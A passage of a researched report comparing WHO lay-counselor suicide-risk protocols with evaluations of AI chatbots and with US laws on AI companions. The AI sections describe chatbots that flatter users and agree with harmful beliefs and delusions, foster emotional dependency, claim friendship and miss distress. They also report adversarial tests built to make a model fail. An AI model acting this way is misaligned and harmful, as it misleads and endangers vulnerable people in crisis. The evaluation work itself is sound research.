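| Whom the helper tells | The supervisor | The supervisor and someone the person trusts | A health promotion officer, who can call on psychologists and psychiatrists |
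| How fast | Immediately | Immediately | Immediately |
| What the helper does meanwhile | Stays with the client and removes means of self-harm if possible | The same, and talks about reasons to stay alive | Continues the therapy alongside any specialist care |

In PM+, the helper asks new clients whether they have had serious thoughts of ending their life, or a plan to do so, in the past month. If so, the helper asks what they have done about it and whether they plan to end their life in the next two weeks. A client with such a plan needs urgent specialist care instead of PM+. If the helper can't tell whether a client has such a plan, the supervisor helps with further questions. A client who has thoughts of suicide but no plan can stay in PM+. The helper then repeats the questions at every session and talks with the client about reasons for living and for dying, with more emphasis on the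 reasons for living.

The newer form has a lower threshold for calling a supervisor. Suppose a woman says that she thinks about killing herself most days but would never do it because of her children. Under the older form, she could continue with PM+ as usual. Under the newer form, the helper would call the supervisor at once and stay with her because she has these thoughts now. If she'd had them only in the past and was now calm, the helper would still tell the supervisor, but without urgency. With the lower threshold, helpers will catch more people who play down their danger, but supervisors will also spend time on many who are in no immediate danger.

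### Why helpers ask directly about suicide

An escalation rule can't work if the helper never learns that the client is suicidal. Many people avoid the subject because they fear that asking about suicide will put the idea in someone's head. WHO calls this belief common but incorrect, and warns that avoiding the subject leaves the person alone with the thoughts.

Helpers also learn to use plain words, because a client can misunderstand a hint. "Have you thought of doing something silly?" is vague, and it implies that the client should be ashamed. In WHO's script, the helper explains that people who feel hopeless sometimes think about ending their life, says there is no need to feel guilty about it, and asks permission to continue before asking explicitly about suicide.

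Even people who answer crisis lines often don't ask callers about suicide. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers* reports a survey in which 26% of counselors at a telephone emergency service never asked concrete questions about suicide, or did so only if the caller mentioned it first. That service didn't require them to ask, but in earlier studies of services that did, counselors assessed the risk in only 50 to 60% of calls. In the survey, counselors who felt well informed about suicide said they asked more readily. This suggests that training would help, though confident counselors may describe their own practice more favorably.

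Helpers may also keep quiet because they fear being blamed. One Friendship Bench health worker interviewed by Abas and colleagues wanted training on suicide so that she wouldn't be jailed for letting a client go ahead with it. A clear rule also protects the helper, because she can show that she followed it.

Asking about thoughts of self-harm once isn't enough. In SUMMIT, a trial of treatment for depression around childbirth, patients answered a question about them every week. *Behavioral Activation for Perinatal Suicide Ideation* (Kaliush, Molina and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15% had such thoughts at the start and 23.6% at some point during treatment. A program that asked only at the first meeting would have missed many of those who had such thoughts during treatment.

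### Violence, psychosis, minors and slow progress

In PM+, helpers respond to a client who might harm someone else much as they would to one with a suicide plan, and they tell the supervisor even if the client doesn't agree. A client in danger from someone else has more say. A woman at acute risk of assault first receives psychological first aid (practical help and comfort in an emergency), and she may also start PM+. If a helper only suspects a sexual assault, perhaps because of rumors, WHO advises talking to the supervisor first. The helper can ask about it gently if the danger may be continuing, but the client decides whether to discuss it. Programs need a plan for violence because it comes up often. In the Friendship Bench pilot, Chibanda and colleagues found that 54 of 320 participants came mainly because of domestic violence.

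Helpers can notice signs of psychosis, though they don't diagnose it. During the first meeting, a PM+ helper watches for clients who can't understand simple questions or follow what is going on, who give bizarre answers, or who seem out of touch with reality. The helper has to compare beliefs that seem strange with what people in the area normally believe, and someone local may do this better than a visiting psychiatrist. Clients who show these signs usually need another service.

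PM+ is only for adults. If someone under 18 shows signs of a mental health problem, the helper connects them with a mental health service, a social service or a local protection network. To follow this rule, the helper must know the client's age. The Friendship Bench trial accepted only adults with a national identity card.

Lack of progress is the reason for referral that takes the longest to appear and is the easiest to overlook. Around the fifth and last session of PM+, the helper and supervisor decide whether a client who hasn't improved should practice alone for a few months, have extra sessions or see a health professional. Clients who are still in severe distress or thinking about suicide should see a health professional. In the Friendship Bench pilot, anyone who was no better by the sixth session went to a nurse counselor.

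This trigger can lead to more referrals than suicide risk. At the start of the pilot, 33 people went to a psychologist or psychiatrist because they were suidical or severely depressed. Six to eight weeks after starting treatment, about 109 of the 320 participants (34%) still scored above the cutoff for a common mental disorder. A program that plans only for emergencies will have nowhere to refer people who are still unwell at that point.

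### What a helper can keep private

Clients need to know the limits of confidentiality before they say something that a helper can't keep private. A PM+ helper explains these limits before the assessment and again at the first session. The helper will regularly discuss the client with a supervisor. The helper will also tell someone, even if the client objects, when the client seems likely to attempt suicide or harm another person, or reveals child abuse or neglect. Local law affects which authorities the helper has to inform.

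This warning may make some clients hold back. But a client who learns about the limits only when the supervisor arrives has good reason to feel betrayed, and may not confide in a helper again. WHO tries to keep the client involved even in an emergency. The client can't prevent the call to the supervisor, but the helper explains why it's necessary and asks which trusted person to contact as well.

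### Four referrals to the psychiatrist

Under the Friendship Bench's routine rules, a patient with a very high symptom score or another sign of risk goes to the supervisor. A patient who is still unwell after six sessions goes to the supervisor, the psychiatrist or both. Abas and colleagues checked how often this happened in 2013. Of the 656 visits with referral data, 228 (35%) led to a referral to the supervisor, for advice or further assessment. Four (0.6%) led to a referral to the psychiatrist, compared with 8% in the 2007 pilot. The researchers suggest that the health workers may have needed the psychiatrist less because they had good support from each other and from senior staff.

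Part of the drop comes from a difference in counting. The pilot's 8% counted people, 33 of the 395 who scored above the cutoff, while the 0.6% counted visits. The pilot figure also included referrals to a psychologist, and a research nurse had checked those people for risk. In all, 948 people came to the bench during the pilot, so about 3.5% of them went to a specialist. Patients averaged just over two visits between 2010 and 2014, so the 656 visits in 2013 probably represent about 300 people, and four referrals would be 1.3% of them. On this rough estimate, the rate fell from 3.5% to 1.3%, a much smaller drop than from 8% to 0.6%.

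The rest of the drop could have less reassuring causes than good support. The psychologist had left and the psychiatrist came only monthly, so the supervisor may have kept patients who would once have seen a specialist. Few patients came often enough to reach the six-session trigger. The health workers, who felt undertrained in this area, may also have missed some suicidal patients.

The figures are even harder to interpret because another 548 visits that year have no referral data. If one in 20 of those visits ended with a referral to the psychiatrist, the year's total would be 31 instead of four. A health worker might forget the form while getting help for someone in danger, or might fill it in more carefully.

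The figures therefore can't show whether the service was missing people at risk. To find out, the service would have needed to record how many patients disclosed suicidal thoughts, who assessed them and what happened next. A low referral rate can mean that helpers are managing well or that they aren't asking patients about suicidal thoughts.

### Should a suicidal client keep seeing a lay counselor?

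A cautious program might end lay counseling as soon as a client mentions suicide. Two studies suggest that this would often be a mistake.

Munetsi, Simms and colleagues (2018), in *Trained lay health workers reduce common mental disorder symptoms of adults*, reanalyzed the Harare trial of the Friendship Bench. At the start, 75 of the 573 participants had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Among them, those offered the Friendship Bench averaged 3.28 out of 14 on the symptom questionnaire six months later, compared with 9.82 for those at the other clinics. Adjusted for differences between the groups, the benefit was 5.38 points, about the same as the 4.86 points for participants without suicidal thoughts. Across the whole trial, 2.3% of the Friendship Bench group had suicidal thoughts at six months, compared with 12.3% of the comparison group.

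According to the trial plan, the lay health workers could get help from a supervisor or psychologist during a session, by phone if necessary. Anyone in the Friendship Bench group who scored at least 20 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire was to see a psychologist immediately while continuing the therapy. The results therefore support lay counseling combined with escalation, but they can't show how much each contributed. The group with suicidal thoughts was also small, and the study measured symptoms rather than suicide attempts.

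Specialist care may not address everything that makes a person suicidal. In Harare, 20.9% of participants who had recently skipped a meal because they had no food reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 7.9% of the others. Someone in that position may need food or an income as well as a psychologist. The Friendship Bench could also refer people to projects where they learned to make and sell goods.

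In SUMMIT, Kaliush and colleagues studied 1,117 patients who had attended at least one session. The odds of reporting thoughts of self-harm fell by 25% with each further session. At some point, 22% of the nonspecialists' patients and 25% of the specialists' patients reported such thoughts. The difference was not significant, but the analysis was too imprecise to rule out a fairly large one. Whenever a patient reported these thoughts, the person treating her, whether a specialist or not, went through a standard set of questions about suicide risk.

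SUMMIT had no untreated group, so some of these patients might have improved anyway. Kaliush and colleagues also report that the odds of such thoughts were 80% lower at three months than during treatment. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because patients had several weekly chances to report such thoughts during treatment and only one at three months. Ten patients didn't improve consistently or got worse in the last sessions. They tended to have more severe depression and trauma symptoms from the start. Weekly questions could help a program notice such patients in time.

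The Harare trial excluded people with suicidal intent, and SUMMIT excluded those at high risk of suicide. Neither compared patients who continued counseling with patients whose counseling stopped. The studies are consistent with the PM+ rule that a client with suicidal thoughts but no plan can stay in counseling, but they don't support relaxing the rule for a client with a plan.

### When a referral leads nowhere

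If a helper stops seeing a client after making a referral, the client may end up with no help. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes interviews with 654 people whom the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988) had referred to health care in 2006 and 2007. About two weeks after the call, on average, 41.9% had followed through. Of those who had not, 151 were suicidal, and only a quarter of that group had found comparable help elsewhere.

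Of the callers who were already in treatment, 76.7% followed through on a referral, compared with 26.1% of those who had no other care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* lists Lifeline callers' own attitudes, the cost and the way services are organized as the main barriers. Giving callers only a phone number does little to address these barriers.

A helper who keeps in touch can find out whether the client ever reached the specialist. In the Harare trial, if a patient missed a session, the health worker sent a message or called. If that failed, the project coordinators tried to reach the patient, and then went with the health worker to the patient's home.

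### Sending police or an ambulance without consent

A lay counselor can sit with a suicidal client until help comes, but a crisis-line counselor can't and may not know where the caller is. An AI companion has the same problem. WHO advises programs that work remotely to find out where the person is during each session, make a safety plan in the first session if one is needed, and keep contact details for emergency services. If a caller seems about to attempt suicide and refuses all help, the counselor must either keep talking and hope that this is enough or send someone against the caller's wishes.

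The best argument for sending emergency help is that a death can't be undone. WHO tells helpers that a client's reasons for dying are most likely temporary, because depression can improve. A person who is furious that a helper called an ambulance may later be glad of it.

*Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports on young people whom a Chinese hotline had assessed as high risk. Of the 1,656 whom the researchers could follow up, 278 (16.8%) carried out a suicidal act within a year. The true share may be higher, since the callers they couldn't reach were more likely to have reported strong suicidal intent.

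For every high-risk caller in the same figures who carried out a suicidal act that year, about five did not, although the hotline's help may have prevented some acts. Those who did act may have done so months after the call. If a hotline sent police to every high-risk caller, most visits would therefore be to people who weren't about to die, and automated detection would add more false alarms.

An unwanted police visit can do serious harm. Hemmo and colleagues point out that suicide is a crime in many parts of the world, so a call to the police could expose the person to prosecution. Even where suicide is legal, the visit can frighten and humiliate someone who only wanted to talk, and they may never mention suicide to a helper again. The person in Elon University's survey who vented suicidal feelings to AI might well stop if it could send the police.

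A policy of frequent intervention could therefore also lead to deaths, by making people hide how they feel. None of these studies followed people after a forced visit, so nobody can tell from them whether such a policy would save more people than it drove away.

Adults have a stronger duty to step in with minors, but trust matters just as much. In *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, helpline staff thought a good relationship and open talk about suicide were the best ways to get young people to disclose danger. They also wanted more support to make protective measures both effective and acceptable to young people.

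The most defensible approach is to try the least intrusive step that could keep the person safe. Before sending anyone uninvited, a helper can call a supervisor, agree on a safety plan with the person, or contact a friend the person chooses. If someone has a suicide plan and the means to carry it out, and refuses all other help, the harm of an unwanted visit is worth risking. It usually isn't for someone who has suicidal thoughts but no plan.

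## How do AI systems perform on the skills expected of lay helpers?

AI systems are good at sounding warm, and the newest ones almost never encourage suicide. They are weaker at listening before they advise, questioning beliefs that are hurting the user, and noticing distress that users reveal gradually. Nobody appears to have scored an AI system with ENACT, so the evidence comes from tests that measure similar skills in other ways. Many of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025 that companies have since replaced.

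### How close the tests come to ENACT

An ENACT rater would mark an AI system on each of 15 skills, and one harmful behavior would put it at Level 1 on that skill. Most AI tests instead add up points or rank models against each other, so a model can do well overall despite a few dangerous replies. One test similar to ENACT is *CARE-Bench* (2025), which rates models on the Counselor Competencies Scale—Revised. That scale was made for human counselors and covers skills such as reflecting what the client said and agreeing on realistic goals.

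For each ENACT skill, the table gives the closest thing that researchers have measured in an AI system.

| ENACT skill | Closest test of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Nonverbal communication and active listening | How much the AI writes compared with the user (body language doesn't apply to text) |
| Verbal communication | Counts of advice given too early |
| Rapport | Ratings of rapport and boundaries |
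| Exploring and normalizing feelings | Counts of replies that rush past an emotion; nothing on normalizing |
| Empathy and warmth | Ratings of empathy and compassion |
| Assessing harm, including suicide | Several large tests |
| Setting goals | Ratings of whether the AI and the client agree on goals |
| Realistic hope | Counts of false reassurance |
| Building on the client's own coping | Whether the AI teaches coping skills, which is a different thing |
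| Psychoeducation | Whether the AI gives relevant information about symptoms |
| Asking for feedback | One part of a wider therapy score |
| Explaining confidentiality | None |
| Effect on daily life | None |
| The client's own explanation | None |
| Involving family | None |

### Listening before giving advice

A Brown University study comes closest to having lay helpers judge AI by their own standards. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) followed seven peer counselors from an online support service between May 2023 and October 2024. The counselors instructed various models to act as a cognitive behavioral counselor, played the client in 110 sessions, and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong. Separately, three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 simulated sessions in which a model answered messages that real clients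 had sent to human peer counselors.

The researchers sorted the problems into 15 ethical violations under five themes: ignoring the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, discrimination and weak handling of crises. For example, the models collaborated poorly when they gave long, authoritative replies that made a session feel like a lecture, or proposed solutions without asking for more context. The peer counselors kept rewriting their instructions to the models for 18 months, but the problems persisted.

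The study lists what can go wrong but not how often, and nobody reviewed human counselors in the same way. The models were also early, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2.

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, measured the same fault in models from 2025. GPT-4.1 simulated seven users with different personalities and ways of coping, all of whom had just learned that a close relative had dementia. Each user asked four models for help, and GPT-5.4 rated the resulting 28 conversations.

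| | Talk-to-listen ratio | Premature problem-solving, per conversation | Crisis skills (out of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.79 | 0.71 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.88 | 0.71 | 31.1 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.26 | 4.29 | 19.6 |

A ratio above one means the model talked more than the user. This matters in a crisis because people under acute stress can take in very little, which is why crisis support starts with listening. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best crisis score but still talked nearly twice as much as the user.

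The ratio is a rough measure, since users can skim a long message, unlike a client listening to a long speech. A better measure is whether the system offers solutions too early, something lay counselors also have to resist doing. If someone has just heard that her husband has dementia, a list of legal documents to prepare may be accurate but still be the wrong reply.

Scholich and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with human therapists and also concluded that the chatbots gave too much directive advice and asked too few questions. Three studies with different methods have now found this fault, but none tested a model from 2026.

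### Warmth and technique

AI systems do best on empathy. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of cognitive behavioral therapy with a chatbot. Each session lasted 30 minutes, according to *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026). A second model monitored the time and the conversation and signaled the chatbot when to move on to the next phase.

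Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, where 40 out of 66 is the usual threshold for adequate therapy. The chatbot reached that threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions and averaged 38.1 after adjustment, while human practitioners in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3. The difference was not statistically significant when the chatbot was compared with only the six most rigorous of those studies.

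The chatbot did better than the humans on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, and worse on the techniques of the therapy. It had trouble identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting its approach to the individual. Hemmo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their refugee helpers, who were competent far more often when they had a manual to follow than in open conversation. The two studies used different scales and clients, so the contrast is only suggestive, but AI may not have the same weak points as the people these programs usually train.

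The comparison with human practitioners was indirect, because the practitioners had treated different clients in other studies. The raters knew that they were scoring an AI. The students had mild problems such as worry or perfectionism, since the researchers excluded anyone in severe distress.

Earlier chatbots also did well on rapport. Sobowale and Humphrey (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, tested the four most popular therapy chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store in June 2024, all built on GPT-4o. The two researchers played two depressed clients and scored the chatbots from 0 to 1 in each area of CAPE, a framework they developed. The chatbots got 0.75 to 1 for rapport and boundaries. They got 0 for therapeutic approach, which covers telling the user what kind of therapy they offer and using its techniques.

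*PSYCHEPASS*, a ranking of 12 models, shows that warmth is a poor guide to the other skills. About 200 people first took part in month-long counseling with several models and commented on the replies. Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) used these comments only to choose which 12 skills to score. The ranking comes from 100 simulated clients, who each talked with every model for 40 to 50 turns, and from an AI judge that repeatedly picked the better of two models.

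GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All six general-purpose models ranked above all six models specialized for counseling or psychology. One of the specialized models, PsyLLM, was rated higher than GPT-5.2 on empathy (139 to 131) but lower on crisis handling (74 to 171).

Chen and colleagues then trained a small model on the judge's preferences. Its win rate on empathy rose from 31% to 82%, but it got worse at handling crises, ethics and making suggestions. They attribute these declines to the training weakening the model's original habit of giving direct advice, but still consider the result effective for therapy. This looks like a bad trade for an AI companion, because users need help in a crisis more than they need extra warmth.

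Some of the Brown practitioners objected to the warmth itself. One psychologist called it "deceptive empathy" when a chatbot says it understands, because it has no experience to draw on. ENACT scores what helpers say and do on the assumption that they are sincere, so it cannot settle this. The objection seems strongest when a chatbot claims a relationship. Most users will recognize "I'm sorry to hear that" as a convention. But in another Brown session, the chatbot told a grieving client, "Oh, dear friend. I see you," which could mislead a lonely person about what they were talking to.

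Normalizing feelings is a separate ENACT skill that none of these studies scored. In the dementia conversations, GPT-5.4 flagged no reply as rushing past an emotion, which is encouraging but much less demanding than normalizing feelings.

### When agreement passes for empathy

A warm helper can still do harm by agreeing with everything the client believes. In one of the simulated Brown sessions, the client felt that she was a burden and that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot replied that she had shared "a very significant pain" and that it was a heavy burden to bear. All the psychologists thought this reply made things worse because it supported her belief, which a therapist would have questioned.

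Such a reply could pass for good listening because it repeats what the client said, names the pain and even calls the belief a feeling, but it goes no further. A counselor might say how much it must hurt to feel unwanted, then ask what her father had said or done to make her think so. That would accept the feeling and leave the belief open to question, which mattered more here because one of the psychologists thought the client seemed out of touch with reality.

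Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. It is hard to catch because empathetic replies and agreeing replies begin with the same words, and the user usually likes the reply. Any harm comes later, when the user acts on the belief or stops looking for other explanations. Herbener told Dolan that existing scales of therapist competence may not be enough to detect sycophancy in chatbots. The harmful behaviors the rater saw in Zurich mostly involved too little warmth, and a rater used to human beginners may not be looking for too much.

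Many AI systems agree with users too readily. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 widely used models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone (cited in Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*).

The risk may grow over a long conversation. *DistressBench*, a test of how models respond to suicide and self-harm, includes 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each in which testers tried to make one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fail (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). The model became sycophantic in 15 of them, encouraged emotional dependency in ten and reinforced psychosis in ten. These results are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the testers were trying to cause failures and the model was a small one. But a person with a fixed false belief may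 press a model just as persistently without trying to make it fail.

Newer AI models reinforce delusions or mania, the most dangerous kind of agreement, less often than older models did. *Announcing Transluce's Mental Health Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce, a research organization, ran more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users in crisis, and AI judges scored the replies for 14 behaviors that clinical experts had helped define. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of conversations, compared with about 2 to 36% for the newest models.

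Even the top of the new range is about half the old rate, but it is still more than one conversation in three, although many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases. Delusions are also the easiest harmful beliefs to recognize, so a model that no longer agrees that the neighbors are sending coded messages might still agree that a user's friends are all against him.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes an exchange in which a simulated teenage girl expressed a wish to escape through suicide. Gemini 3.1 Pro called this a "desire for peace" and then suggested distractions, without acknowledging the danger or referring her to anyone. A lay counselor might well normalize her despair by telling her it is understandable, but Gemini's gentle rewording made the suicidal wish itself sound reasonable.

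### Suicide risk in an obvious crisis

Untrained human helpers did worst at asking directly about suicide, and early chatbots were poor at what comes after that question. When a client in the Brown study wrote that she felt lonely and depressed, the chatbot replied that it couldn't help and that she should talk to a professional or someone she trusted, but it gave her no number to call. She had been talking about rejection, and one psychologist saw the reply as another rejection.

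In Sobowale and Humphrey's test, the GPT Store chatbots scored 0.67 to 0.75 for monitoring and risk. That area covers both tracking a user's symptoms over time and responding to a suicidal statement, so the score alone doesn't show which of the two the chatbots failed.

In an older study that included human therapists for comparison, Moore and colleagues gave models short descriptions of users with common mental health symptoms. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters. The models responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the 16 therapists.

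Newer models do much better when the danger is obvious. In the companion chatbot test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked the simulated teenager about suicidal intent in their first reply, as WHO wants helpers to do. Across the whole test, their rates of "high-intensity" harm were still 8 to 12% for Claude and 10 to 23% for GPT-5.5. Transluce found almost no cases of the newest models encouraging or assisting suicide, and found that they connected users with human help much more often than older models did.

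A helper who recognizes a crisis must also respond well to it. For the main part of *DistressBench*, clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should contain. AI judges then checked 25 models' replies against these lists.

| Part of the response | Share of weighted criteria met, median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | 98% | 99% |
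| Avoiding harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognizing the crisis | 83% | 93% |
| Practical resources | 70% | 87% |
| De-escalation | 46% | 75% |

Models perform best on skills that only require restraint and worst on those that require action. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis, it left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinician wanted. The model still pointed to some human help in most of these conversations. It never offered any in 5.5% of them, or about 2% of all fully recognized crises.

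The median model met 71.4% of the criteria overall, but it met all of them in only 2.3% of conversations. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, did so in 40.4%. ENACT's Level 3 has a similar all-or-nothing rule, but it covers only basic skills. The *DistressBench* criteria go beyond basic skills and include disclaimers that most models leave out, so a low rate of perfect replies doesn't mean that nearly every reply was unsafe. There is also no fair human comparison. The clinicians' reference answers met 98.7% of the criteria, but the clinicians wrote and revised them with the criteria in hand.

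### Distress in passing remarks

People in crisis don't always say so. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes how the company mpathic tested six models with 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases. A second set of role plays covered eating disorders and included users who presented their symptoms as discipline or fitness.

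Peart and colleagues studied the same weakness in a way that isolates its cause. They worked with three community support workers in London, whose job resembles a lay helper's more than a psychiatrist's. Together they wrote a 21-message conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They included five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at one of three levels of seriousness. In a mild version, the user apologizes for being slow after sleeping badly. No single remark amounts to a crisis, but the five together should worry a listener.

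In some conversations, all five remarks came in the last message, while in others they were spread out, with the fifth in the last message. Two of the support workers had decided how strongly a model should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. An AI judge classified the model's reply to the last message.

| Replies that met the support workers' standard | Remarks together | Remarks spread out |
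|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers' expectations hardly changed when the remarks were spread out, but four of the models nearly always fell short of them. The models may still have detected the distress. GPT-5.5 suggested some kind of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios.

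The method probably makes some models look worse than they are. These figures count only the last reply, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor ten messages earlier got no credit for it. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning and ran the models without the extra instructions and safety filters that companies add to their apps. The support workers already knew what the five remarks meant when they set the standard, and no one tested whether they would notice the same remarks while helping someone with dinner.

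But these limits applied to all six models, so they can't easily explain why Claude Opus 5 did so much better than GPT-5.5. Peart and colleagues suggest that the difference may depend on how each company tells its models to weigh a user's wellbeing against the request, but their data can't confirm this.

The test also leaves out the skill that ENACT rates highest here. A model that asked how the user was coping got the same mark as one that vaguely suggested seeing a doctor. The scripted user couldn't answer the question, whereas a lay counselor would learn something from the answer and could follow up on it.

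Transluce's results also suggest this weakness. The worrying replies that remain in new models often occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. For example, it might help write a short story whose details suggest it is about the user's own suicide, or occasionally a farewell note. This matters because people often confide in a general assistant while asking for help with something else.

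### Coping, hope and the client's own view

There is little evidence on the remaining skills. Sobowale and Humphrey scored the GPT Store chatbots between 0.83 and 1 for conversational ability, which included teaching ways to cope and giving relevant information about symptoms. In ENACT, the coping skill starts from what the client has already tried, so a chatbot that recommends breathing exercises to everyone would do badly on it despite scoring well on Sobowale and Humphrey's measure. One of the Brown peer counselors made a similar complaint, that the model always tried to give advice even when nobody needed any.

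The four 2025 models did fairly well on hope. Fonseca and colleagues counted false reassurance less than once in every three conversations for each model, and never for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Kind people can find it hard to avoid false reassurance, as the peer supporter in the Zimbabwean role play did.

Asking for feedback is one item on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, worth at most six of the 66 points. A chatbot could therefore reach the threshold for adequate therapy without ever asking whether the session was helping. This omission could matter more for an AI than for a human counselor, who can often see from a client's face that a suggestion has gone wrong.

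No study appears to have tested whether AI systems ask for the client's own explanation of the problem, but the Brown study describes a chatbot that didn't. A client from the Global South wrote that she had broken her family's rules and that her mother was hurt. The chatbot told her that other people's actions and words don't define her worth. One psychologist said that this reply had nothing to do with her culture, religion or values. Asking what the rules meant to her would have been more useful, and might have shown whether she wanted to involve her mother. The helpers in Zurich weren't especially good at this skill either.

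Confidentiality is a more serious gap in the evidence, since it was one of the untrained human helpers' worst skills. Sobowale and Humphrey checked whether a chatbot or its platform described its privacy policy, but that doesn't show whether a chatbot would tell users who else might read the conversation before they confide in it.

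## What do laws and companies already require of AI companions?

California and New York require AI companions to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Illinois bars companies from offering AI as therapy. As of December 2026, none of these states requires companies to prove that their AI companions have basic helping skills, to have anyone review the conversations, or to connect users who are in danger with a person. Stricter laws for minors take effect in 2027. Some companies already do more than the law requires.

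### The duty to refer in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who offers a "companion chatbot" in the state. It defines this as a system that can respond in a humanlike way, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service or productivity are exempt, as are some video game characters and smart speakers. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. This matters because most people who confide in AI seem to use ChatGPT.

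California's SB 243 requires a company that operates a companion chatbot to have a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must show a message referring them to a hotline or text line. The company must publish details of the protocol, and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, but the law doesn't assign a state agency to enforce it.

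New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours after that. They don't have to report anything to the state. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund.

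The New York law covers fewer products. It applies to systems "designed to simulate" a human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A company could argue that this exemption covers a general assistant, even if many people confide in it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have sought wording in chatbot safety laws that would exempt some of their key products.

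In both states, the duty to refer begins when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires the AI companion to ask about such thoughts, though WHO's lay counselors must. Over an evening, a user may mention sleeping badly, losing a job and giving away a pet without saying anything that triggers a referral.

### What California will count

From July 1, 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They will describe their protocols and state how many crisis referral messages they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. The office will publish the data.

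An earlier version of the bill would have made more information available. It required regular independent audits and counts of how often the company detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators later replaced the audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some supporters after this and other changes, according to another California Legislature analysis.

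The remaining count of referrals will be hard to interpret because a company whose system misses most suicidal users will report fewer referrals than one whose system catches them, and may look safer. The Friendship Bench's referral records had the same problem. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but companies don't have to report how accurate those methods are or whether anyone contacted the crisis line.

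### Illinois and the legal definition of therapy

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars any person or company from providing or advertising therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for paperwork such as scheduling and notes, but they can't let it communicate with clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and can impose penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The law doesn't include a crisis protocol or require regular reports.

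It is unclear whether the law applies to a general assistant. Its definition of therapy includes any service provided to improve a person's mental health, which could cover many emotional conversations with ChatGPT. But OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy, and the law exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

The law also exempts peer support, but it defines this as nonclinical help from people with lived experience, so AI companions don't qualify. Lay counselors have no exemption either. A community health worker who delivered a WHO treatment in Chicago without a license might be breaking the same law as a therapy chatbot, even though there is far more evidence for her work than for the chatbot's.

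California has a narrower limit on roles. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* describes a second state law, AB 489, which forbids developers to state or imply that a licensed health professional is providing an AI system's output. AB 489 still allows a chatbot to offer advice on depression, as long as it doesn't pose as a psychologist.

### Federal action and lawsuits

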